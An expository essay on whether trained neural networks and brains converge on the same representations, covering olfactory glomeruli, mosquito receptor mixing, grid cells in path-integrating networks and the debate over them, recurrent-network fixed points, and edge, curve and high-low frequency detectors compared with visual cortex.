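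The plan varies more than its usual summary suggests. Teşileanu, Cocco and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptation of olfactory receptor abundances for efficient coding*, note that in mammals the neurons with one receptor type can supply from 2 to 16 glomeruli. In their model the extra glomeruli add no information, because two that receive the same signal differ only in noise. Migratory locusts depart from the plan in another way, because many of their receptors respond to very few odorants.

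### A network trained to sort smells

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving the olfactory system with machine learning*, built a network with the fly's proportions: 50 receptor types, 500 sensory neurons, 50 units representing the cells that take input from the glomeruli, and 2,500 Kenyon cells, the small cells of the insect's mushroom body. Each artificial smell was a list of 50 receptor activities. There were 100 classes, each with two "prototype" smells, and the network had to assign each smell to the class of its nearest prototype. Before training, every sensory neuron carried every receptor type, and every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, all with random strengths.

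After training on a million smells, the network classified new ones correctly about 75 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent by chance. Each sensory neuron had lost all but one of its receptor types, and each glomerular unit had kept about ten inputs, all from neurons with the same receptor. The Kenyon cells averaged 3 to 7 inputs each, close to the real fly's six or so. Their inputs looked randomly chosen, as they do in the fly.

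The researchers fixed the number and size of the layers in the first network, so they also trained a second one that could distribute 2,500 units over successive processing steps as training required. It funnelled the signals from 500 sensory neurons into about 50 strongly active units and then spread them over nearly all 2,500. The narrow middle layer therefore forms even when the researchers don't build it in. The wide last layer is less distinctive, since the octopus's vertical lobe has one too, and so, according to *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, do the hippocampus and many machine-learning systems.

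Wang and colleagues also allowed only positive weights in these layers, since the corresponding synapses in the fly are excitatory. When they lifted this restriction on the connections into the glomerular units, the network classified smells just as well but formed no glomeruli.

The reason is fairly simple. Wang and colleagues argue that the network does best when its glomerular units are uncorrelated, so that none repeats what another has signalled. Suppose that the receptor types vary independently, each with variance σ², and that two units add up their activities with weights aⱼ and bⱼ. The covariance of the two units is then

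σ² × Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ.

If no weight is negative, no term in this sum can be negative, so the total is zero only if the two units have no receptor type in common. Fifty units can divide fifty receptor types this way only by taking one each, which is the arrangement seen in glomeruli. If weights can be negative, some terms can cancel others, and countless mixtures of receptor types work equally well. For the same reason, two networks can have identical representational geometry without a single matching unit.

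Wang and colleagues conclude that the smell circuits of flies and mice converged because of an underlying logic, not shared principles of development. The network makes shared development an unlikely explanation, since it was trained and did not develop as an animal does. But it matched the fly only after the researchers gave it a property of the fly's neurons, so the circuits may still be similar because they are built from similar parts.

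The comparison with the mouse is weaker. Wang and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of receptor types, N, and fitted curves to the number of inputs, K, that each cell in the last layer kept. The fit was K ≈ 0.37 × N^0.82 when the classes were fixed, and K ≈ 2.84 × N^0.12 when the classes kept changing and the network had to keep learning. At N = 50, both formulas roughly match the fly's six inputs. At N = 1,000, the first predicts about 106 inputs and the second about 7, while indirect estimates for the mouse range from 40 to 100. The first prediction is close to that range, but the fly data could not have shown which formula to trust.

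### Maximising information

A network trained to classify smells might have glomeruli only because of the task it was given. Fernández del Castillo and colleagues, at Harvard, used efficient coding instead and asked which wiring preserves the most information about the smell, whatever the animal goes on to do with it. They modelled the sensory neurons' responses r to a list of odorant concentrations c as

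r = φ(E W c) + noise.

Here W is a table of how sensitive each receptor is to each odorant, E is a table of how much of each receptor each neuron carries, and φ is a curve that levels off as the neuron approaches its maximum response. Every neuron has the same total budget of receptors to divide up. The quantity to maximise is the mutual information

I(r; c) = H(r) − H(r | c),

where H(r) measures how varied the responses are overall and H(r | c) how much they still vary when the smell stays the same. Because this is very hard to compute, the researchers maximised a stand-in that they could estimate reliably. They optimised W first, then E, then the connections to the glomeruli.

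They compared the result with the fruit fly larva, which has 21 olfactory neurons, each with its own receptor type. Another group had already measured the receptors' sensitivities. In both the model and the larva, sensitivities ranged over about six orders of magnitude. Several receptors usually responded to each odorant, but some odorants activated many more receptors than others, over a wider range of concentrations. In the model, these were the common odorants. Nobody can yet say whether the same is true of the larva, because natural smells are hard to survey. Real animals presumably make exceptions for rare but important odorants, such as toxins and pheromones, which mutual information doesn't favour.

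When the researchers optimised E for a circuit of this size, neurons that started with random mixtures of receptors ended up with one receptor each. This result could have been circular, because the researchers had assumed one receptor per neuron when optimising W, but optimising E and W together gave similar results.

Mixing signals from different receptors makes them harder to tell apart when there is noise. Levelling-off aside, if one neuron carries 60 per cent receptor A and 40 per cent receptor B, and another the reverse, their signals differ by only 0.2 × (A − B). Two unmixed neurons would differ by the full A − B, five times as much. Without noise this wouldn't matter, because later cells could recover A and B from either pair, but noise can obscure the smaller difference. This matches the simulations, in which mixed and unmixed neurons did equally well when noise was extremely low,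 and unmixed neurons did better at realistic levels.

In a larger circuit with 60 receptor types and 1,260 neurons, roughly the scale of an adult fly, the optimised neurons typically still carried a handful of receptors each. On a scale where 1 means one receptor per neuron, they started at 0.74 and finished between 0.74 and 0.84, depending on the simulated environment. Neurons that started with one receptor kept it, so both arrangements were stable. *New AI-Based Framework Could Explain Why Evolution Gave So Many Species* (John, 2026) quotes Venkatesh Murthy, one of the senior researchers, as saying that random architectures trained in this way "robustly converge on the way animals do it", which is true of the larva-sized model but not of this larger one.

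The cause was that optimisation had given many receptors in the larger model nearly the same sensitivities. If two receptors always respond alike, a neuron loses nothing by carrying both. When the researchers shuffled the table of sensitivities to break up this redundancy, the scores rose to between 0.84 and 0.97. They think real receptors lie somewhere between the two tables, and most of the alternatives they tried also favoured one receptor per neuron. Their view is plausible, but it means the result at adult scale depends on an assumption about receptors as well as on the principle of efficient coding.

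### The mosquito that mixes its receptors

Many olfactory neurons in *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads dengue, break the rule of one receptor type per neuron. The standard plan implied separate neurons, receptors and glomeruli for body odour and for carbon dioxide, as Rockefeller University's *Unlocking the mystery of how mosquitoes smell humans* explains. Herre, Goldman and colleagues (2022), in *Non-canonical odor coding in the mosquito*, reported that many of the neurons carry several receptor types, sometimes from different gene families. Electrical recordings showed that these combinations help determine which odorants a neuron responds to. Adavi and colleagues (2024), in *Olfactory receptor coexpression and co-option in the dengue mosquito*, analysed gene activity in 46,000 neurons from mosquito antennae and found that half of the olfactory subtypes carry more than one receptor.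 *A single-nucleus transcriptomic atlas of the adult Aedes aegypti mosquito* reports the same pattern in the mouthparts and feet.

Gene activity alone doesn't establish that both receptors affect a neuron's firing, and *Single-cell RNA sequencing unravels mosquito biology and host–pathogen interactions* leaves that question to future recordings and behavioural tests.

The mixing may also be a by-product of how receptor genes duplicate. A newly duplicated gene often sits beside the original and responds to the same controls, so both are active in the same neuron. Most of the pairs that Adavi and colleagues found are close neighbours in the genome. Some biologists suspect that such pairs share a neuron only until separate controls evolve. A minority lie far apart, and duplication explains these less easily.

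Lienkaemper, Younger and Ocker (2025), in *When non-canonical olfaction is optimal*, offer an adaptive explanation. They also started from efficient coding, and they found that each arrangement is best in some environments. Mixing receptors helps when the sources that matter to the animal give off odorants that occur together, while irrelevant sources add odorants of their own. For example, suppose a neuron adds the signals from two receptors, each for a different odorant in human body odour. When a person is near, both signals rise, so the sum rises twice as much as one receptor's signal would. If the background affects the two receptors independently, its fluctuations grow only by a factor of √2, so the person stands out about 1.4 times as clearly. A mosquito searching for a particular blend among many other smells seems to face this situation.

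The Harvard study gives this explanation less support than its publicity suggests. John writes that mixing may be useful where odorants often appear together or where receptors have similar sensitivities. In the published paper, similar receptors make mixing harmless but not advantageous, and changing how odorants cluster in the environment has little effect. The preprint reported that some mixing became favourable as odorant concentrations varied more, but the published version finds only a weak dependence on this variation. Fernández del Castillo and colleagues suggest several reasons for the disagreement with the Boston study. One is that Lienkaemper and colleagues concentrate on circuits with fewer neurons than receptor types, which have to mix receptors or leave some out, while the Harvard circuits have more neurons than receptor types.

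The best wiring depends on which odorants occur together in the Boston study's model, and on how much the receptors overlap in the Harvard study's. This supports the view that learners facing the same problem reach the same solution more than the view that all learners reach a single solution. If one circuit were best for every animal, the mosquito should have it too. Yet the fruit fly's neurons resemble the mouse's more than the mosquito's in this respect, even though the mosquito is a much closer relative of the fly. Common descent doesn't predict that pattern, but a dependence on circumstances could, if flies and mice face problems that are alike in the relevant ways and mosquitoes face a different one.

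A defender of the single solution could reply that the mosquito has not yet evolved it, and the duplicated genes make that a serious possibility. The conditional claim also has a weakness, because it can accommodate almost any result. Until someone measures natural smells well enough to predict which animals should mix their receptors, a theorist can always suppose an environment that suits the wiring. A fair test would be to survey the smells that several unstudied insects encounter, predict their wiring, and only then examine their neurons.

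### What the wiring leaves open

The shared plan gets information about odorants into the brain, but it doesn't determine which smells the animal will treat as the same kind of thing. Teşileanu and colleagues point out that mutual information stays the same under any reversible transformation of the responses, so it can't determine this either. A circuit that represents banana as close to pear can carry exactly the same information as one that represents it as close to petrol.

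Wang and colleagues chose the categories in their experiments. In one version, the network had to keep learning new classes and was given five at a time, with 16 examples of each. It could learn them with up to 80 per cent accuracy by changing only its final connections, while the wiring from the glomeruli to the Kenyon cells stayed fixed. In another version, the network also had to label smells as attractive, repellent or neutral. Its last layer then split into two groups of cells, much as the fly has separate pathways for learned and innate responses, but the researchers had decided in advance which smells were attractive.

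Real flies may have a similar flexibility. *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors* (Krishnamurthy, Hermundstad et al., 2022) argues that disordered wiring into the Kenyon cells spreads each smell so widely that a fly can learn whether the smell is good or bad using even a small, arbitrary group of these cells.

Some grouping does occur before the final stage. Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *Restructuring of olfactory representations in the fly brain around odor relationships in natural sources* that the fly's receptor neurons represent odorants as similar mainly when the odorants are chemically alike. In the mushroom body, similarity depends more on whether the odorants occur in the same natural sources, and the pattern differs from what random wiring would produce. A mouse, which lives among different sources, could therefore share the fly's wiring plan and still group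 the same odorants differently.

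## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

Wang and colleagues' smell network formed glomeruli only when they restricted it to positive weights. The same difficulty arises with networks trained to navigate, some of which develop a brain-like pattern. Researchers have trained thousands of these networks and disagree about whether the task or their own choices produce the pattern.

That pattern belongs to grid cells, neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many spots on the floor, which form a regular lattice where each spot has six neighbours. Grid cells come in groups called modules. The lattices in a module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another, so together they cover the floor. A rodent has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly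 1.4 from one to the next. Place cells in the hippocampus, by contrast, fire at one or a few irregularly placed spots. Neuroscientists have recorded grid cells in mice, rats and bats. These mammals may all have inherited the cells from a common ancestor, so an artificial network is a more independent comparison.

### What path integration requires

Path integration means working out where you are by adding up your own movements:

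x(t + Δt) = x(t) + v(t) Δt,

where x is position and v is velocity. A network that does this has to store its current estimate and shift it by the right amount at each step. Researchers therefore use recurrent networks, whose state at each step depends on the previous state as well as on the new input.

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why a lattice suits this job. In a corridor with 60 positions, using one place cell per position makes the update easy, because a step to the right always activates the next cell along, but it requires 60 cells. Irregular combinations of active cells could cover the corridor with far fewer, but the network would have to learn separately what a step does to each combination. Three modules that repeat every 3, 4 and 5 positions need only 12 cells. Together they give each position its own combination,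 and a step to the right moves every module on by one cell, wherever the animal is.

### The claim that grids emerge from training

In 2018 two groups reported that networks trained to path-integrate had developed grid-like units. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei called the result surprising. Banino and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that such units "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues proposed a mathematical account of when these patterns form. They developed it further in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023).

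The 2023 paper criticizes earlier work, pointing out that Cueva and Wei's lattices were square and that the best of Banino and colleagues' units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Sorscher and colleagues' own networks did produce hexagonal lattices, under two conditions. First, the units' activity could not fall below zero, which is also true of a neuron's firing rate. Second, the output that the network had to learn to produce (its target) was the activity of a set of simulated place cells instead of coordinates. Each place cell was most active at its own spot and had to have a ring of suppressed activity around it, a shape that can be made by subtracting a wide Gaussian bump from a narrow one (a "difference of Gaussians").

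The ring matters because it determines which repeating patterns are useful for producing the target. In one dimension, a narrow bump of height α₁ and width σ₁ minus a wide bump of height α₂ and width σ₂ contains waves of frequency k in proportion to

α₁σ₁ exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − α₂σ₂ exp(−σ₂²k²/2).

Without the second term, this is largest at k = 0, which means uniform activity that doesn't repeat. The second term mainly removes low frequencies, so with suitable heights the peak moves to a frequency above zero. The network can then produce its target most efficiently from waves of about that frequency. Three such waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a hexagonal lattice on a floor, and according to the theory, requiring activity to be non-negative favours this combination.

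Sorscher and colleagues obtained the same patterns from three architectures, including a simple feedforward network that received place-cell activity and never integrated a path.

### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often a network that learns to path-integrate also develops grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks on simulated walks around a square arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, the training method and how the network had to output its position. They counted a network as having learned the task if its error was below 10 centimetres. They counted it as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of sixfold symmetry.

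Most of the networks learned the task, but in a summary of the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues report that fewer than 10 per cent of the successful ones had possible grid-like units. That figure probably overstates the support for the original claim, because they searched mostly around settings already known to produce grids.

Lattices formed in networks trained on a "difference of softmaxes", but not in networks trained to output coordinates or plain Gaussian bumps. The difference of softmaxes is a close relative of the difference of Gaussians in which each set of bumps is rescaled to add up to 1. The earlier papers had described a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the accompanying code used the softmax version. When they trained networks on the target as described, no lattices formed. They also trained 1,086 networks on differences of Gaussians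 with heights for which the theory allows lattices. One matched the softmax networks, but two further runs with the same settings and different random starting weights did not.

Real place cells vary in size and often fire in several spots. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells these properties, the networks tracked position just as accurately but had no grid cells. Even the networks that did form lattices nearly always had a single module, with a spacing determined by the width the researchers had chosen for the target bumps.

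### The reply

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that hexagonal grids emerge robustly when their theory predicts them and not otherwise. On this view, the failures in the sweep confirm the theory.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) replied in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that their complaint was about researchers picking an improbable target that produces grids and then presenting the grids as a natural result of path integration. They said they had never objected to fine-tuning itself. They argued that the theory is about the targets rather than path integration, since networks that receive no velocity signal also form lattices from them.

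Some of the disagreement is about experimental results. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that lattices depend heavily on the width of the target bumps. A width of 12 centimetres worked well, but 11 or 13 worked much less often. In reply, Sorscher's group showed reliable lattices from 11 to 13 centimetres in networks with 4,096 units instead of 1,024. Schaeffer and colleagues then repeated their wider sweep, from 8 to 20 centimetres, with the larger networks and still found that the lattices were highly sensitive to width. Sorscher's group also released code that produced square lattices from plain Gaussian targets. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these lattices depended on a high rate of dropout (switching off randomly chosen units during training) and on particular training settings, and that the network could path-integrate well without them.

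The two sides agree that path integration alone isn't enough, since Sorscher and colleagues also list the suppressed ring in the training target as essential. It is still unclear whether the brain has anything like that target. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) checked the theory's assumptions about place cells against biological data and concluded that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in the trained networks.

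### Which constraints produce grids

Dorrell and Whittington think that sensitivity to settings is not fatal, since the brain could simply use the settings that work. They regard the unrealistic place cells as the more serious problem. But they also review models that avoid such targets, and conclude that grid cells are the best code for position under a particular combination of demands. Their own calculations, for a small number of neurons whose activity can't be negative, gave these results:

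| Demand on the code | Extra separation between positions always counts | Only separating easily confused positions counts |
|---|---|---|
| Represent position | Place cells | Cells with several irregular fields |
| Represent position and allow path integration | One grid module | Several grid modules |

With plenty of neurons, place cells were best in all four cases. The condition in the right-hand column matters because a code made of several modules distinguishes positions by their combinations, and gains little from separating two already distinct positions further. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models that develop several modules without having them built in, their own and one from Schaeffer's group. Schaeffer's group, the leading critics of the original claim, have therefore trained networks with more realistic grids than the ones they criticised.

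*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes a recurrent network trained without position targets. The network learns to predict its next sensory input from distorted earlier inputs and signals about its own movement. Each unit either excites or inhibits all the units it connects to, as neurons generally do. Both grid and place cells form in this network, although place cells dominate under some settings.

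The circuits still differ from the brain's. In the standard model of the entorhinal cortex, some cells respond to both lattice position and direction of travel, and they shift activity across the module as the animal moves. Dorrell and Whittington report that connections estimated from recordings fit this scheme. In ordinary recurrent networks, however, path integration seems to depend on units that fire in parallel bands, and the networks can do it without their grid units. Grid units in a trained network may therefore play a different part in the computation than grid cells do in the brain, even though their firing patterns match.

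For animals that move in three dimensions, most theories of this kind also predict a densely packed lattice, but recordings show grid cells with irregularly scattered fields.

### How much selection discounts the evidence

Suppose, for illustration, that any network that path-integrates has a 0.9 chance of forming grid cells under one hypothesis and a 0.1 chance under a rival. If researchers choose their settings without regard to the brain, train one network and find grid cells, the likelihood ratio is 9. That raises the first hypothesis from 50 to 90 per cent for a reader who started out neutral between the two.

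Now suppose that they know what grid cells look like, try up to thirty settings and publish the first success. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success under the rival is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96,

and under the first hypothesis it is almost exactly 1. The ratio falls to about 1.04, and the neutral reader moves from 50 to 51 per cent. The published network could be identical in both cases.

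Researchers did carry out something like this search. Sorscher and colleagues write that they changed the training procedure in ways that encouraged regular hexagonal grids like those in the brain. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report grids in several kinds of network, but "under a proper setting of training parameters", which is a weaker claim than their title. Schaeffer and colleagues think it highly unlikely that anyone would have predicted grid cells from path-integrating networks if neuroscientists had not already found them. Hand-wired models of the entorhinal circuit have a better record of prediction. They implied that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relationship in different environments and behavioural states, and later experiments confirmed this.

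Researchers should discount the evidence less for settings they can justify without mentioning grids. Requiring nonnegative firing rates is one such setting, since no neuron can fire at a negative rate, but the suppressed ring has no such justification. So the evidence is much stronger for the claim that learners form grids under certain constraints than for any claim about learners in general.

A close statistical fit to brain recordings does not make up for the selection. An earlier study had found that some of these networks predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as other mice did, even though the networks had few grid cells and only one module. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the better-fitting networks simply offered the regression more independent patterns to combine. They measured this with the participation ratio,

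(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance of activity along the i-th direction. Ten equally strong directions give a value of 10, while one dominant direction gives a value near 1. Networks with higher values did predict the mouse data better. They called this preliminary, but two other groups found a similar relationship in monkey vision and human hearing.

### Fixed points: what the networks do share

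Thousands of networks in the sweep solve the same task without sharing a pattern of unit activity, but they could still share something more abstract. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, looked for such common structure in networks trained on simpler tasks. For each of three tasks, they trained 2,880 networks, using 30 random starts for each of the 96 combinations of four architectures, two activation functions (the rules that turn a unit's input into its output), three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty.

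The researchers compared the networks' geometry by finding the linear transformation that best aligned the main patterns of activity in each pair. The networks clustered by architecture and activation function. In one task, some trained networks resembled untrained ones more than they resembled trained networks with a different activation function. A high similarity score can therefore reflect how two networks are built more than what they have learned.

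The researchers also compared fixed points. A recurrent network updates its state h by a rule hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where x is the input. A fixed point is a state h* that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant:

h* = F(h*, x*).

Close to a fixed point, the network behaves almost linearly,

hₜ − h* ≈ J (hₜ₋₁ − h*),

where J is a matrix that shows how a small disturbance changes from one step to the next. If disturbances shrink in every direction, the fixed point is stable, like the bottom of a bowl, and the network can use it to hold a memory. If they shrink in some directions and grow in others, it is a saddle, like a mountain pass, from which the state runs down to one side or the other.

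In one task, the network had to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, on each of three input channels. Networks typically solved this with eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of values, and saddles between them that steered the state from one memory to another. Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network near each of its fixed points 100 times, recorded where it ended up, and drew the results as a graph. The graphs were very similar across architectures. In a second task, the network had to generate a wave at a requested frequency, and each frequency had one fixed point with an oscillation around it. In the third, the network had to add up one noisy signal while ignoring another, and it kept the running total along a line of approximate fixed points.

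The agreement was not complete. In the adding task, the arrangement of fixed points still clustered by activation function, and the more elaborate architectures spread the sum over more dimensions. The method requires networks to have the same number of fixed points, so in the memory task the researchers discarded those with an unusual number. These were under 10 per cent of the total, but they were the most likely to differ from the rest.

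Some of the agreement follows from the tasks. Three channels with two values each have eight combinations, and a network that must remember any of them without further input needs eight lasting states. The saddles are less obviously necessary, so their recurrence is more informative.

The same reasoning applies to navigation. When the velocity is zero, a path integrator's position estimate should not change, so a successful network needs something close to a fixed point for every position it can distinguish, at least for the duration of the task. This is true whether or not the network has grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues expect this pattern more widely. They suggest that any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs will form some representation of round red objects, but that how this representation is spread over individual units will depend on the system.

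## Edge, curve and texture-boundary detectors in image networks and visual cortex

Image classifiers are a partial exception to the variation that Schaeffer and colleagues expect between individual units. Researchers keep finding units with similar preferences in separately trained classifiers, and some of these units resemble neurons in visual cortex. In most cases neuroscientists had described the neurons first, so people examining the networks knew what to look for. But researchers found high-low frequency detectors in a network before anyone reported something similar in an animal.

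### Oriented edges

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats, and by 1962 they had described two main kinds. A simple cell responds to an edge at one angle and in one exact position. A complex cell also prefers one angle, but it keeps responding when the edge shifts slightly or when its light and dark sides swap. The standard model of a complex cell takes two Gabor filters at the same angle, with stripes a quarter of a cycle apart, and combines their outputs g₁ and g₂:

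r = √(g₁² + g₂²).

As a striped pattern slides past, one output falls while the other rises, so r hardly changes.

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a program with no task beyond describing photographs economically can arrive at filters like those of simple cells. It took small patches from photographs of natural scenes and tried to rebuild each one by adding together patterns from a set that it was learning. If I is the patch, φᵢ are the patterns and aᵢ is the amount of each, the program minimised

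E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ).

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt patch. The second penalizes the use of patterns, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Suppose S(a) is the size of a, one of the options they considered. The sizes then add up to 4 for four patterns in amounts of 1, but only 2 for one pattern in an amount of 2, although the squared amounts add up to 4 in both cases. The program therefore does best with a few strongly active patterns, which is what "sparse" means here. After it had processed many patches, most of its patterns were small, striped and oriented. Principal component analysis, which removes correlations but doesn't reward sparseness, produced patterns that stretched across the whole patch.

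The resemblance to real neurons is imperfect. In 2002 Dario Ringach measured simple cells in macaques and found that many had shorter, blobbier receptive fields than sparse coding had predicted. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the scene that affects it, together with the pattern it responds to most strongly there. In 2007 Rehn and Sommer matched the measurements more closely by limiting how many patterns could be active at once. The general form of the filters seems to follow from natural images and some kind of efficiency constraint, but their exact shape depends on what that constraint limits.

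An image classifier is trained for a different objective, which is only to reduce labelling errors. Yet its first layer usually consists mainly of Gabor filters and detectors for contrasting colours. Two such different objectives lead to similar filters, which suggests that the images largely determine the filters.

The match with complex cells is less independent. Convolutional networks, the usual design for image classifiers, apply the same filters at every position and build tolerance to shifts over successive layers. The design goes back to a 1980 network by Kunihiko Fukushima, who drew on Hubel and Wiesel's account of the cortex. InceptionV1, a classifier that Google introduced in 2014, has units like complex cells in its second layer. They combine edge filters at similar angles, including pairs with light and dark reversed. Training produced these weights, but people who had read about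 complex cells chose an architecture that favours such combinations.

### Feature families and curves

Olah's group studied InceptionV1 most closely. They sorted the 1,056 units in its first five layers into families, whose members typically detect the same thing at different angles or in different colours. The first two layers mostly contain edge and colour detectors. The third adds detectors for short lines, corners and tiny curves. The fourth, mixed3a, has detectors for larger curves, small circles and triangles. The fifth, mixed3b, has detectors for boundaries between objects, patches of fur and eyes, and crude ones for very small heads.

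These families are a working classification, and the group considered some of them real and others merely convenient. The classification also borrows terms from neuroscience, such as "complex Gabors". A count of the families that have a counterpart in the brain would therefore partly reflect how people chose to name them.

The group tested curve detectors more thoroughly than most. They showed the units synthetic curves at different rotations and found that each unit responded most strongly to curves facing a particular way, with a radius of around 60 pixels. They found from the weights that each detector adds up the outputs of smaller edge and curve detectors arranged along its preferred arc. They later set such weights by hand, without training, and obtained working curve detectors, which is good evidence that they had understood the circuit.

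Neuroscientists already knew of neurons that respond to curves. Around 2000, Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor showed monkeys large sets of simple shapes while recording from neurons in V4, a visual area a few stages beyond V1. Many responded to a curve of a certain sharpness at a certain place on the outline, such as a sharp point on the lower left.

The curvature of a circle of radius r is 1/r, so doubling a shape's size halves the curvature at every point on its outline. A unit that prefers a 60-pixel radius should therefore stop preferring the same part of a shape once the shape grows. El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy found in 2016 that the responses of about 70 per cent of V4 neurons instead fitted curvature multiplied by the object's size, which stays the same as the object grows. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 seem closer to a component of this size-independent code than to the full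 code.

In 2018, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair made a fairer comparison by testing AlexNet, an earlier image classifier, with the same shapes used to test V4 neurons. They found many units whose selectivity for the curvature of an outline approached that of exemplary V4 neurons, including when the shape changed position. The match is real, but they were looking for a kind of tuning already known from monkeys, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the neurons from the network.

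### High-low frequency detectors

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) described a feature they had not expected. Fifteen of the 256 units in layer mixed3a respond when one side of their receptive field contains high spatial frequencies and the other side contains low ones. Spatial frequency is how rapidly light and dark alternate across an image, so fine texture has a high frequency and a smooth or blurred surface has a low one.

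The researchers established this in several ways. They started from random noise and adjusted it to make a unit as active as possible, which produced an image with fine texture on one side only. They also generated batches of images that had to excite the unit while differing from one another, and the contrast in frequency remained in all of them. In real photographs, the units often responded to a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the head feathers of a hummingbird, but they also responded to the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen, where the texture changes within a single object. Finally, the researchers varied the angle of the border and the ratio between the two frequencies in artificial images. Each unit preferred a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen units covered all 360 degrees.

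The wiring turned out to be simple. Let W(c, p) be the weight that a detector gives to an earlier unit c at position p. Schubert and colleagues approximated these weights as

W(c, p) ≈ H(c) s(p) + L(c) t(p),

where H(c) and L(c) are never negative and give each earlier unit's membership in two groups, while s(p) and t(p) give the weight on each group at each position. One group turned out to respond to high frequencies at any angle, and the other to low frequencies. The two position maps were nearly opposite, so that wherever the high-frequency group excites the detector, the low-frequency group inhibits it. All the detectors draw on the same two groups and differ in how they arrange them in space.

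The next layer uses these detectors mainly to find the borders of objects. Of the 20 units in mixed3b most strongly connected to them, eight help to detect boundaries. Many of these units ignore which side has the finer texture and combine the frequency cue with edges and changes of colour.

Schubert and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. The same two groups of inputs appeared in three other networks they analysed, including ones without the architectural bottleneck that might have encouraged this arrangement in InceptionV1. They also found approximate versions in an AlexNet trained on photographs of places. But all these networks learned from photographs, and photographers often focus on a subject and let the background blur, so high-low frequency detectors could be a response to camera lenses.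 Schubert and colleagues thought the detectors might be more general, and suggested that natural vision systems might also commonly use frequency as a cue.

### Two-part cells in the mouse

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) have since found something similar in mouse V1. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, they studied which changes to an image leave a neuron's response intact. Earlier researchers had mostly tested changes they had thought of in advance, such as sliding a set of stripes. Ding and colleagues instead used a model of the neurons to generate the changes.

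On the first day they showed awake mice 5,100 photographs, each for half a second, while a microscope recorded calcium signals from thousands of neurons in V1's upper layers. Overnight they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response from the photograph, correcting for eye movements, pupil size and running. For photographs not used in training, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, after adjusting for the neurons' own unreliability.

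The team then used the model to find an image that excited each neuron as much as possible. Starting from noisy copies of this "most exciting input", they produced 20 "varied exciting inputs" by minimising

L = (1/n) Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ).

Here n is 20, rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, and r* is the predicted response to the most exciting input. The first term is zero once every rᵢ reaches 85 per cent of r*. The second term rewards a large distance d between the two most similar images, so the images become as different as possible while still exciting the neuron.

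On a later day the researchers showed these varied images to the same neurons. The responses averaged 75 per cent of the response to the most exciting input, below the 85 per cent the model had predicted. Similarity to the most exciting input alone does not explain this result, because control images that were even closer to it, but differed from it in random directions, produced only 55 per cent of the response that the varied images did. The neural activity also differed enough between the varied images for a decoder reading the whole recorded population to identify which of two images the mouse was seeing, with a median accuracy of 80 per cent.

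Some neurons behaved like simple cells, and a few like complex cells. Many others had receptive fields in two parts, one requiring a fixed pattern and the other responding to different crops of a larger texture. To test this, the team built new images from a fixed part and a texture part. In the animals, these images produced 86 per cent of the response to the varied exciting inputs, compared with 31 per cent for images made entirely of texture. Masking the fixed part of the most exciting input reduced the response to 74 per cent, and masking the variable part reduced it to 33 per cent.

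In 76.5 per cent of the neurons, the variable part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part. The researchers then gave the model photographs of birds with the bird and its background replaced by different gratings. Of the modelled V1 neurons, 99.1 per cent preferred an image with a border to a uniform grating. The best border was a change in frequency alone for 39.2 per cent, a change in orientation alone for 21.6 per cent, and a change in both for most of the others. Andreas Tolias, a senior member of the team, told the University of Göttingen that a brain needs signals of this kind to separate an object from its background.

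### How close the match is

The preprint *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025) ended its abstract by suggesting that "universal visual representations" govern biological and artificial systems. The published abstract omits this claim, but a short passage in the paper's discussion says that the two-part fields closely parallel high-low frequency detectors and may be a feature common to both kinds of system. Unlike Pospisil and colleagues, who did so for curves, the researchers did not run the same test on neurons and network units.

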